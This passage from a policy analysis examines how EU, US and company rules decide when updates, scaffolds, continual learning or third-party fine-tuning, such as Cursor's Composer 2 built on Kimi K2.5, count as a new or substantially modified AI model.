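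Anthropic's October 2024 policy compared each model with the last one that had gone through a comprehensive assessment. Two successive updates that each doubled effective compute would together trigger a new assessment, although neither would alone. If Anthropic had compared each version only with the one before it, it could have kept releasing twofold updates indefinitely without triggering a comprehensive assessment.

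The policy that took effect in February 2026 depends more on Anthropic's judgement. The company now publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, covering the risks from its models as a whole. If it deploys a model that it considers significantly more capable than those in the last report, it has to explain how the new model changes the analysis. It is less clear whether this requirement applies to a better scaffold for an existing model, and Anthropic might cover that only in the next regular report.

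The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, also used a numerical threshold. It called for evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled. The April 2025 version instead lists the kinds of release that need assessment, including any agentic system that substantially advances the capability frontier, even if only OpenAI's staff use it. Significant changes in how OpenAI deploys an existing model, such as releasing its weights or adding major features, also need assessment if the old reports no longer reasonably apply.

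OpenAI's list suits agents better than a compute multiple, since a new scaffold or tool can meet its criteria directly. But an outsider can check a multiple more easily than a judgement that an old report "no longer reasonably applies". The best policy would probably combine OpenAI's list with Anthropic's old calendar rule, so that testers would still examine a change within six months even if nobody thought it significant.

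These policies are no longer purely voluntary, because SB 53 requires large developers to state in their published frameworks when they consider a model substantially modified.

### When an update makes a new system

The EU has a different rule for high-risk AI systems. Before selling one, the provider carries out a conformity assessment, which demonstrates that the system meets the Act's requirements. A "substantial modification" means that it needs another. Article 3(23) defines this in wording that the July 2026 amendments left unchanged, as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. Put as a formula, a change to a system already on the market or in service is substantial if it is

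unplanned AND (it affects compliance OR it alters the intended purpose).

"Unplanned" means that the provider didn't foresee or plan the change in the initial conformity assessment. Even a large change is therefore not substantial if the provider planned for it.

Changes to an agent's scaffold can reopen an assessment. Recital 128 of the AI Act, which Pacchiardi and colleagues quote, gives a change of software architecture as an example of a change that may affect compliance. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Brussels think tank CERRE, suggests that official guidance should list the kinds of change that can alter a system's risks. Its list includes changes to the model and to human oversight, external tools, agent scaffolding, revised system prompts that unlock new abilities, and looser filters.

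CERRE's main example is a retailer that buys a tool for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. The personnel department then starts using it to decide on promotions, gives it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that judges video recordings. These changes would probably be substantial if nobody had anticipated them in the initial assessment.

Smaller changes are harder to classify. The retailer might use the same tool for all its vacancies, retrain it on the past year's applications, or lower the cut-off for the shortlist. Each could change who gets an interview, even though lowering the cut-off leaves the code and training data unchanged. The tool's vendor might also replace the general-purpose model inside it with a newer version, which could greatly affect its accuracy. Both models may comply with the model rules, but the hiring tool could still need a new assessment.

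A new assessment may take less work than expected. CERRE points to the Commission's Blue Guide, a general handbook on EU product rules, which says companies needn't repeat tests on aspects that a modification didn't affect. If a hiring agent gets a new video feature, its provider could presumably reuse earlier cybersecurity tests, as long as the feature doesn't create a new way to attack the system.

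CERRE wants routine updates to stay outside the rule so that providers aren't afraid to improve their systems. CERRE members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported or contributed to the series in which the paper appeared, and companies like these would benefit from a narrow reading of "substantial". But the paper also raises the option of periodically checking whether many small updates have added up to a substantial modification, which these companies might like less.

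It seems worth comparing each update to an AI system with the version originally assessed, as well as with the previous one. Suppose each monthly update makes a hiring agent half a percentage point less accurate for applicants over 50. No single update looks important, but after a year the agent is six points less accurate for them. A regulator could catch this with little effort by requiring providers to make both comparisons.

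It isn't clear when an update happens. Companies often send a new version to a small share of users and compare the results with the old one. CERRE notes that this could count either as research on the new version or as deployment of a modified system. The Act exempts testing before a product reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. The Act offers a supervised route for real-world tests of high-risk systems, but CERRE finds no equivalent for general-purpose models.

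The rule is also of little use for general-purpose agents, because most of them have never had a conformity assessment, so there is no assessed version to compare an update with. A seller that has excluded high-risk uses of its coding agent can add any number of tools without making a substantial modification. CERRE describes how an agent connected to a company's records could start contributing to decisions about staff although nobody chose to use it for that. But the Act's rule on changes of purpose assumes that a person made the change.

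### Agreeing on changes in advance

Since Congress changed the law in December 2022, medical device manufacturers have been able to ask the US Food and Drug Administration to authorise a plan for future updates, called a predetermined change control plan, along with the device. If a later change follows the plan, the manufacturer can release it without a new application.

The FDA's guidance on AI devices asks for a plan for changes in three parts. The manufacturer first describes each planned change, including whether it will be automatic and whether it will be the same on every device. It then explains how it will collect data, retrain the software, test the result and deliver the update. Finally, it assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, including how they might affect one another.

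The plan for software that predicts which surgical patients will have serious complications might allow the manufacturer to retrain the software every year on data from recent patients and test it on data from 5,000 others. The manufacturer could release the new version only if it still identified at least 90% of the patients who had complications in every age group. It couldn't release a version that identified 93% overall but only 88% among patients over 80. The plan wouldn't cover adding recommendations for anaesthetic doses, so the manufacturer would normally need a new authorisation for that change.

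A plan like this can work for some agents. For the agent that drafts discharge letters, the plan could allow newer base models, larger token budgets and a few named tools, if each update passed the same tests of accuracy and privacy. Writing a plan for a general-purpose agent would be far harder, because there is no agreed set of tasks on which it has to keep performing well.

CERRE gives an example of a problem that can arise even with a good plan. A hospital uses one system's risk scores to set the alarm thresholds in another, which monitors patients after surgery. The first system's provider updates its software within its plan, and the scores become more accurate. But the monitoring system was calibrated on the old scores, so it may now give worse warnings even though its own provider hasn't changed it. The same could happen to an agent that relies on someone else's model or tools. A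 plan should therefore require the provider to warn customers before an update changes the outputs that other systems receive.

The EU's definition of substantial modification allows something similar, since planned changes don't count. But the FDA reviews the plan, whereas providers of most Annex III systems carry out the conformity assessment themselves. CERRE notes that providers can choose how broadly to define that assessment. A provider that wrote "future model upgrades" into its documentation might claim to have planned for almost any change. Officials could prevent this by accepting a planned change only if the provider had also specified the tests the change must pass.

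### Models that keep learning

All these rules depend on each update having a date. A model capable of continual learning would adjust its own weights as people used it, so it might never have a fixed version to test.

Wilf-Townsend wrote in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (December 2025) that no laboratory had released a general-purpose model that learns continually in the way a human brain does. Some products come close. The coding company Cursor was updating its Tab model several times a day, and several laboratories had memory features that carry information about a user between sessions. But a memory stored as text does not change the model's weights, and a developer that releases updates several times a day can still test at least some of them first.

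Wilf-Townsend mainly worries that use could give a model new abilities or weaken its safeguards. An audit before release would miss both changes. He imagines a model whose developer took effective precautions and which a software company adapted for insurers. An insurance agent's daily work gradually teaches the model to discriminate illegally. The insurance agent didn't intend this change and may not know how to detect it. Placing duties on the developer doesn't fully solve the problem, because the important changes would happen after the stage the developer knows best.

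If each user had a separate copy, even training compute would become ambiguous. Training a model with 30 billion parameters on 56 million tokens takes about 10^19 FLOP. If a million copies each received that much training, the total would be 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold for systemic risk, but each copy would account for only a millionth of it. If the provider merged what the copies had learned into one shared model, the whole amount should count. If the copies stayed separate, it would make more sense to count each one alone, but a regulator would then have a million slightly different models to supervise.

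Under Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act, changes to a high-risk system that continues to learn aren't a substantial modification if the provider determined them at the initial conformity assessment and recorded them in the technical documentation. For instance, a provider could specify that a hiring tool may adjust to new job titles but must keep its error rates for men and women within two percentage points of each other.

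Prediction alone may not be enough to keep that promise. Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no technique that can bound how much a given amount of fine-tuning will change a model's behaviour, and they doubt that anyone will develop one soon. In deep learning, nobody can generally predict how new data will affect a model before training it on that data.

A provider could still test the model after it has learned something and before it uses the new weights. It might save the weights every night, run a fixed set of tests, and go back to the previous day's version if the results were outside the agreed limits. This would turn continual learning into a series of frequent updates, which FDA-style plans can handle. For separate copies, the provider could test a random sample. If one copy in a thousand had become dangerous, and the tests always detected it, a sample of 3,000 would include at least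 one such copy about 95% of the time. But sampling would leave most of the dangerous copies in use, so the provider would also need to find out what caused the change and stop it elsewhere.

Wilf-Townsend expects continual learning to create pressure for constant monitoring, and warns that monitoring each user's copy could threaten privacy. Regulators could instead restrict what a model may learn from use, for example by letting it learn a customer's vocabulary while keeping the parts that produce refusals fixed. It is unclear whether developers can reliably separate the two. If users keep the weights on their own computers, neither approach would work without their cooperation.

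The table compares how the rules treat five changes a developer might make to its own hosted model or to a high-risk system built on it. The manufacturer of a medical device with an FDA plan could make any of these changes without a new application if the plan covered the change and the updated device passed the agreed tests.

| Change | EU classification of the model | EU Code of Practice | Developers' policies | EU rules for a high-risk system |
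|---|---|---|---|---|
| New system prompt | Same model, normally no notification | Report needs an update only if the effect is material | Usually no new assessment | New assessment if the change is unplanned and affects compliance or purpose |
| Larger reasoning budget | Same model, with no added training compute | Code names inference compute; update if the effect is material | Anthropic's old six-month rule would eventually catch it; OpenAI retests if its old reports no longer apply | Same test as for a prompt |
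| New tool | Same model, but may reopen an accepted exemption | Code names additional tools; update if the effect is material | OpenAI assesses significant new features; Anthropic may wait for its next Risk Report | Often substantial if unplanned, especially if the system can now act with less supervision |
| Reinforcement-learning run | Same model, but the compute counts and may require notification | Code names further post-training; update if the effect is material | Both companies reassess if they judge the gain in capability significant | Substantial if unplanned and it affects compliance |
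| Continual learning | Probably the same model while the provider runs the training; unclear how to count compute across copies | Continuous assessment, with an update once the effect is material | Regular reports may catch gradual change | Not substantial if the changes stay within limits that the provider set and assessed in advance |

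## When a third party's changes create a new regulated model

When a provider retrains its own model, the EU treats the result as the same model. If another company retrains it, that company may become the provider of a new model. A recital of the AI Act says that companies can modify or fine-tune models "into new models", but the Act doesn't specify when this happens, so the Commission proposed a test in its guidelines.

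### The one-third rule

A downstream modifier is a company that changes a general-purpose model without being its original provider or acting on that provider's behalf. The European Commission treats the modifier as the provider of the altered model only if the modification leads to "a significant change in the model's generality ...".

Judging that directly would take a lot of testing, so the Commission adds an indicative criterion that a company can check with arithmetic. The modifier counts as a provider if

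modification compute > original training compute ÷ 3.

If the modifier retrains the whole model, the comparison depends only on the number of training tokens, because the number of parameters is the same. If the original developer trained the model on 15 trillion tokens, another company would have to train it on more than 5 trillion to pass the threshold, far more than ordinary fine-tuning uses. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may meet the criterion today and calls it "primarily forward-looking".

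The threshold is relative because the same modification takes more compute on a bigger model, and the Commission wanted to treat companies making the same modification equally. Training on 10 billion tokens takes about 6×10^19 FLOP for a model with a billion parameters and 6×10^21 FLOP for one with 100 billion. A fixed threshold between those figures would cover a company modifying the larger model but not one modifying the smaller model, even if both used the same data in the same way.

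This explains why the threshold should rise with the number of parameters, but not why it should rise with the amount of original data. Suppose two models are the same size, but one was trained on 3 trillion tokens and the other on 30 trillion. A company becomes a provider if it trains the first on another 2 trillion tokens, but not if it does the same to the second. The reason may be that a model trained on more data is harder to change. That seems plausible for general knowledge, but much less so for refusals, which OpenAI trained out of gpt-oss with little loss of general ability.

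A modifier may not know how much compute the original model took. If it can't reasonably be expected to know and can't estimate the figure, the Commission substitutes a fixed threshold:

| Original model | Fallback threshold | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| In the systemic-risk class | About 3.3×10^24 FLOP | A third of 10^25, the Act's threshold for the class |
| Any other general-purpose model | About 3.3×10^22 FLOP | A third of 10^23, the Commission's indicator of a general-purpose model |

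The fallback is usually stricter than the normal rule. If a model outside the systemic-risk class took 6×10^24 FLOP to train, a modifier that knows this can use 2×10^24 FLOP before it becomes a provider. A modifier that can't find this out can use only a sixtieth as much. Companies therefore have a reason to ask for the training compute figure before they start modifying a model.

The effect can reverse for designated models. Suppose the Commission designates a small but dangerous model that took 2×10^24 FLOP to train. The normal threshold for a modifier would be about 6.7×10^23 FLOP, but a modifier that couldn't estimate the original compute could use five times that amount before reaching the fallback threshold. The fallback is therefore too generous for small, dangerous models, which designation is meant to catch.

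The guidelines also leave open how to count a chain of modifications. If three unrelated companies in turn each add training worth 30% of the first model's compute, the last version has had extra training worth 90% of that compute, but none of the three companies has passed the threshold.

It can also be unclear who made a modification. Some developers let customers fine-tune a hosted model by uploading data, without giving them the weights. The Commission suggests that control over the weights may be an important factor in such cases. If so, the original provider would often count as having made the change.

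### What the new provider owes

A modifier that becomes a provider can limit its technical documentation to the modification, and its copyright policy and public summary of training data to the data it added. If it is based outside the EU, it must also appoint a representative in the EU.

These narrower duties do not apply if the original model was in the systemic-risk class. The European Commission then presumes that the altered model also has high-impact capabilities, and the modifier must notify the Commission and take on all the safety duties for that class. The Commission reasons that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the systemic risk.

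That reasoning implies that the original provider should be able to foresee the effects of smaller modifications, but it may not know about them. As Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out, the Act doesn't require modifiers to tell the original provider anything, although that provider has to keep its own documentation and risk assessment up to date. A developer could require modifiers to report changes in its licence, but this won't help much with someone who downloads the weights to misuse them.

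CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains that a company selling a finished product can have duties for both the product and the model inside it. The company can also become the model's provider without changing the model. If a developer outside the EU clearly excludes the EU in its distribution terms, but another company puts the model into a product and sells it there, the Commission regards the second company as the model's provider.

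### Composer 2

Composer 2, a model from the coding company Cursor, is one of the clearest examples of a modification above the threshold. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor started with Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. It continued pre-training the model on a large dataset of mostly code, then used reinforcement learning on realistic programming tasks, updating all the weights.

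A Cursor executive said that about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 came from Kimi K2.5. If s is the original model's share of the total, the size of the modification relative to the original is

(1 − s) ÷ s.

With s at 0.25, the modification used three times as much compute as the original, or nine times the trigger. For the next version, Composer 2.5, Cursor's reported share was 85%, which puts the modification's compute at about 5.7 times the original's and 17 times the trigger. Cursor would have stayed below the threshold only if the original model had accounted for at least three quarters of the total compute.

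These are round figures from the company, and "compute" could mean FLOP, chip-hours or money. If the executive meant chip-hours, the share probably understates Cursor's contribution in FLOP, because Cursor trained on new Nvidia B300 chips with low-precision arithmetic, which lets a chip do more operations per hour. The Commission counts low-precision operations the same as any others.

The guidelines' counting rules could lower the figure. If the original model is outside the systemic-risk class, only compute that contributes directly to updating the weights counts. Cursor might argue that this excludes the practice attempts its model generated during reinforcement learning. But eight ninths of Cursor's compute would have to be excluded before the modification fell to a third of the original model's compute. Generating a token takes about a third as much computation as training on it, so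 the practice attempts alone are unlikely to make up that much unless Cursor discarded most of them. Composer 2 therefore meets the criterion, unless the executive's figure was badly wrong.

Under the guidelines, a qualifying modification would make Cursor a provider without a Commission decision, so the company has to do this calculation and act on the result.

### Does the total pass 10^25 FLOP?

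Composer 2 could enter the systemic-risk class even if Kimi K2.5 never did, because Composer 2's training compute total includes the compute used to train the weights Cursor started from.

Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them for each token, so the usual formula gives 6 × 32 billion FLOP per training token. The table shows the totals for several assumed amounts of training data, taking the reported shares at face value and assuming that Composer 2.5 has the same original model:

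| Assumed training tokens for Kimi K2.5 | Kimi K2.5 (FLOP) | Composer 2 (FLOP) | Composer 2.5 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 trillion | 9.6×10^23 | 3.8×10^24 | 6.4×10^24 |
| 10 trillion | 1.9×10^24 | 7.7×10^24 | 1.3×10^25 |
| 15 trillion | 2.9×10^24 | 1.2×10^25 | 1.9×10^25 |
| 30 trillion | 5.8×10^24 | 2.3×10^25 | 3.8×10^25 |

Composer 2 passes 10^25 FLOP if Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2.5 on more than about 13 trillion tokens, and Composer 2.5 passes it if Moonshot used more than about 8 trillion. Neither amount would be unusual, since even the 600-million-parameter model in the Commission's example used 36 trillion. Composer 2 is therefore probably above the threshold, and Composer 2.5 very probably is. Kimi K2.5 itself would have needed about 52 trillion tokens to pass it.

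Composer 2's margin may be small. If Kimi K2.5's training used 15 trillion tokens, Cursor could report 8.9×10^24 FLOP and still be within the 30% error the Commission allows. But if Cursor's best estimate was above 10^25 FLOP, it had to notify the Commission.

Cursor could still argue that Composer 2 lacks high-impact capabilities, but its own results would make this difficult for coding. Composer 2 scored 61.3% on CursorBench, a private benchmark built from Cursor's engineers' real sessions, between Claude Opus 4.6 at 58.2% and GPT-5.4 at 63.9%. Cursor would need to show that the model was well behind in other fields, or persuade the Commission that such a specialised model shouldn't count as one of the most advanced.

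### Is a coding model general enough?

All of this assumes that Composer 2 is a general-purpose model. If it isn't, Cursor has no duties under Chapter V for the model, however much compute Cursor used.

Cursor could argue that Composer 2 is too narrow to count as a general-purpose AI model. The Commission excludes models that only play chess or sharpen images, for example, even if their training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP. Cursor calls Composer 2 a specialised model for software engineering and attributes its low running cost to specialising entirely in coding.

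But those models can do only one kind of task, while programming involves many. Composer 2 follows instructions in ordinary language, searches the web, answers questions, writes plans and monitors long-running jobs. It can write software for a bank, a laboratory or a criminal. The Commission counts code as text, and regards text generation as unusually general because a model can use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason.

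Composer 2 also started as a general-purpose model, Kimi K2.5. Training on code may have weakened some of its other abilities, but probably didn't erase most of them. Comparing the two models on law, medicine and other subjects far from programming would give the best evidence. Cursor compares them on three benchmarks, but these all test software work, so they can't show how much of the other abilities remains. From what Cursor has described, Composer 2 still seems general enough to count as a general-purpose model.

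If Cursor had removed most of the model's abilities, leaving it able only to write code, that would have been a significant change in generality, which is one of the Commission's reasons for treating a modifier as a provider. But that change could also take the model out of the general-purpose category. A company can therefore reduce its duties by making a model narrower, which is reasonable if the remaining ability is harmless, but not if it is a dangerous one such as hacking.

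### Training a model inside its scaffold

During reinforcement learning, Cursor trained Composer 2 in the same scaffold as the finished product, with equivalent tools, rather than training the model in isolation and then building an agent around it. Cursor also ran a separate copy of its production servers so that tools such as code search would behave as they do for customers.

Cursor also trained Composer 2 to summarise its own work when its context window filled up. When an attempt succeeded, training reinforced the summaries that had helped. OpenAI's scaffold for Codex triggers compaction from outside the model, whereas Composer 2's weights contain some of the skill of compacting well. Cursor found that training the model this way produced fewer errors than prompting a model to summarise.

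This makes it harder to tell how much the model changed. Cursor reports the following scores for the original model and the modified one:

| Benchmark | Kimi K2.5, Cursor's scaffold | Kimi K2.5, self-reported | Composer 2, Cursor's scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0% | None given | 61.3% |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3% | 50.8% | 61.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1% | 73.0% | 73.7% |

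On SWE-bench Multilingual, which tests bug-fixing in several programming languages, the gain over Kimi K2.5 is 8.6 points if both models run in Cursor's scaffold, but only 0.7 points if the comparison uses the score that Kimi K2.5's developer reported. An official with only this benchmark could reasonably conclude either that the modification mattered or that it barely did.

The 25-point gain on CursorBench is harder to dismiss. Its tasks have vaguer instructions than those in public benchmarks and need much larger changes, with a median of 181 lines of code compared with 7 to 10, so they may be closer to what customers want. But some of the gain probably comes from familiarity, because Cursor wrote the benchmark and trained Composer 2 in the scaffold that runs it, while Kimi K2.5 was new to both.

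To judge whether the modification was significant, a regulator should test both models in Cursor's scaffold and in at least one other. Testing in Cursor's scaffold would show what its customers gained, while testing in another would show how much of the improvement someone could take elsewhere if the weights leaked.

### A scaffold never reaches the threshold

Cursor's reinforcement learning counts towards the one-third rule because it changed the weights, but its work on the scaffold doesn't count. If Cursor had left Kimi K2.5 unchanged and only improved the tools, memory and instructions, its modification compute would have been zero, so it would not have exceeded the one-third threshold.

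In terms of the compute-equivalent gains described earlier, a scaffold with a gain of 5 is equivalent to adding four times the original training compute. That is twelve times the amount that triggers the rule, but the scaffold does not count toward that threshold.

The Commission's broader test probably doesn't cover scaffolds, because the guidelines apply it to someone who modifies the *model*, and a scaffold leaves the model unchanged. The test refers to capabilities, so one could argue that a model gains a capability when a scaffold lets people use it for something new. But that reading would treat every new tool as a modification of the weights, which stretches the wording a long way and would make nearly everyone who builds an agent a model provider.

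XBOW says its hacking agent got far more out of GPT-5 than OpenAI's assessment had suggested. Even if that is entirely correct, the one-third rule would not make XBOW the provider of GPT-5. The Commission can consider tools when it decides whether to designate a model, but designation would put the duties on OpenAI. XBOW, which built the dangerous addition, would have no model duties, and breaking into computers isn't one of the uses that make a system high-risk.

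There is a similar gap for fine-tuning that uses little compute. The eight-person firm imagined earlier used only 10^23 FLOP to remove the refusals from a model trained with 2×10^26 FLOP. Its threshold would be about 6.7×10^25 FLOP, more than 600 times what it used, yet the change made the model much more useful to criminals.

The broader test could matter here, because the firm modified the weights and arguably changed the systemic risk significantly. The compute threshold is only indicative, so the European Commission could still treat the firm as a provider. However, the Commission says in its answers to frequently asked questions that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original compute. A small firm that read this would reasonably conclude that it would not be treated as a provider. If the Commission wants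 to reserve the right to pursue dangerous modifications below the threshold, it should say so in both documents.

### A fixed threshold in California

Under the final version of California's vetoed SB 1047, a company that fine-tuned a covered model would have become the developer of a new covered model if the fine-tuning used at least 3×10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The original model would normally have been covered if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million.

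For a model trained with just over 10^26 FLOP, California's fixed threshold of 3×10^25 FLOP is close to the EU's one-third rule. The gap widens as models grow. Fine-tuning a model trained with 10^27 FLOP would need more than 3.3×10^26 FLOP to reach the EU's threshold, but only 3×10^25, or 3% of the original, to reach California's. California's fixed figure makes more sense for the largest models if the concern is the absolute amount of new ability a company can add.

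The cost condition would rarely have mattered at first. If a chip performs 4×10^14 useful operations per second and costs $2 an hour, 3×10^25 operations cost about $42 million, well above the $10 million minimum. As computing gets cheaper, the cost condition would become harder to meet than the compute threshold and would exempt companies that the compute threshold alone would cover.

SB 1047 would not have covered Composer 2 as a fine-tuned model, because its base model, Kimi K2.5, was almost certainly trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations. The bill therefore had a gap for companies that turn an ordinary model into a very capable one.

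California's SB 1047 dealt with scaffolds more explicitly than the EU does. A copy of a model that someone fine-tuned with less than the threshold amount, or combined with other software, was a "covered model derivative". The bill required the original developer to take reasonable care to prevent such derivatives from posing unreasonable risks of critical harm, even if it had never seen the scaffold. Critics, particularly supporters of open-weight models, objected to making a developer answer for changes it couldn't control.

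### What a change is for

Article 25 of the EU AI Act asks a different question about finished systems. A company other than the original provider becomes the provider of a high-risk AI system in any of three situations:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that the system becomes high-risk.

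None of these depends on training compute. If a recruitment agency buys a general-purpose agent, connects it to a folder of CVs and offers it as a tool for ranking applicants, the agency has changed the agent's purpose and becomes the provider. Adding a scaffold, a system prompt or even a new label can be enough to make a company the provider.

The original provider then stops being the provider of that particular system, but it must give the new provider the information and technical help it reasonably needs. This duty does not apply if the original provider clearly specified that its system was not to become high-risk. Sellers of general-purpose agents are likely to write such exclusions, which can therefore also release them from the duty to help. The agency may then have a full set of duties and a supplier that owes it little help under this rule.

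The three approaches give very different answers to the same changes:

| Change by someone other than the developer | EU one-third rule | SB 1047, if it had become law | Article 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor trains Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5 | Cursor becomes a model provider | Not covered, since the original is too small | No change unless the product is high-risk |
| A small firm removes a frontier model's refusals | Far below the threshold, though the broader test might apply | Original developer keeps its duties | No change unless the product is high-risk |
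| A security firm builds a hacking scaffold | No new model provider | Original developer keeps its duties if its model is covered | Hacking is not a listed use |
| An agency turns a general agent into a hiring tool | No new model provider | Original developer's duties concern only critical harms | The agency becomes the system's provider |

Article 25 handles the hiring tool well because the law already lists hiring as a sensitive use. To cover the hacking scaffold in the same way, legislators would have to regulate systems designed to find and exploit software flaws. They could limit the rule to agents that work largely without supervision, so that it doesn't cover ordinary security tools.

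### Adding a test of consequences

In *The Regulation of Fine-Tuning* (2025), Philipp Hacker and Matthias Holweg propose combining a compute threshold with "consequence scanning", which would require whoever modifies a model to consider whether the change introduces a new risk or worsens an existing one. A company could then become a provider because its change added risk, even if the training used little compute.

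This would suit the firm that removes refusals. It doesn't need an expensive evaluation to know that its version will comply with requests the original rejected, since that was the purpose of the training. A hospital that fine-tunes the same model on discharge letters could record why it expects no serious new risk and carry on.

Hacker and Holweg would also align the AI Act with the Product Liability Directive, so that a company that becomes a new provider under the Act also becomes a new manufacturer under the Directive. One test would be simpler than two, and companies would know that taking on more responsibility for compliance also meant taking on more responsibility for harm. But the two laws protect people from different things. A modification could make a boiler controller more likely to injure someone without changing the model's systemic risk. A shared test could therefore impose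 a model provider's duties because of an ordinary product hazard, or let a company avoid liability because the model hadn't changed enough.

The main difficulty with consequence scanning is that modifiers would judge their own changes. A careless company may not notice a risk, and a dishonest one won't record it. Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's refusals by accident, so a company with harmless intentions and data might misjudge the risk. A short standard test before and after the modification would catch some of these cases, and for many models it would be inexpensive.

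### Who can carry the burden?

Sophie Williams, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung (2025) consider a wider set of options in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*. Governments could regulate modifiers directly, require the original developers to reduce the risks from modification, or rely on softer tools such as voluntary guidance and clearer liability rules. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung expect duties on the original developers to be necessary. Direct duties on modifiers may also be justified where modifiers can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

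The proposed order makes sense for hosted models. A developer that offers fine-tuning through its own servers can screen the training data, test the resulting model and refuse to run it. It can do this once for thousands of customers, most of whom have no safety staff. With open weights, the original developer can do little after release, so the second part of the proposal matters more. Unfortunately, modifiers of open-weight models are also the hardest to find.

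The usual objection to regulating companies that modify models is the burden on small firms. A Commission spokesperson quoted in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* said that many European businesses modify existing models instead of developing their own, and that those making small modifications should not be "unduly burdened" with the full set of obligations. Even a few weeks of legal and technical work could cost such a firm more than the fine-tuning did.

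The one-third rule protects most of these firms, but unevenly. At the chip price assumed above, reaching a third of 10^25 FLOP costs about $4.6 million, which a small company is unlikely to spend by accident. But the Commission's example of a model with 600 million parameters took only 1.3×10^23 FLOP to train, and a modifier would reach a third of that for about $60,000. A start-up that extensively retrains a tiny model can therefore become a provider while a richer company that makes a frontier model more dangerous does not. The start-up's duties would be light, and lighter still if it released the result as open source, but it seems wrong to prioritize regulating the start-up over the richer company.

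Judging every modification by its consequences would create a worse problem, since people publish large numbers of fine-tuned models and most are harmless. Legislators could instead name a few changes that always need attention, whatever they cost. Obvious candidates are removing safeguards from a model in the systemic-risk class, training one specifically to attack computers, and building a scaffold for that purpose. The company responsible could begin by sending the regulator and the original provider a short notice of what it had changed. This would take a small firm a day or two and would give the original provider some of the information that modifiers currently have no duty to pass on.
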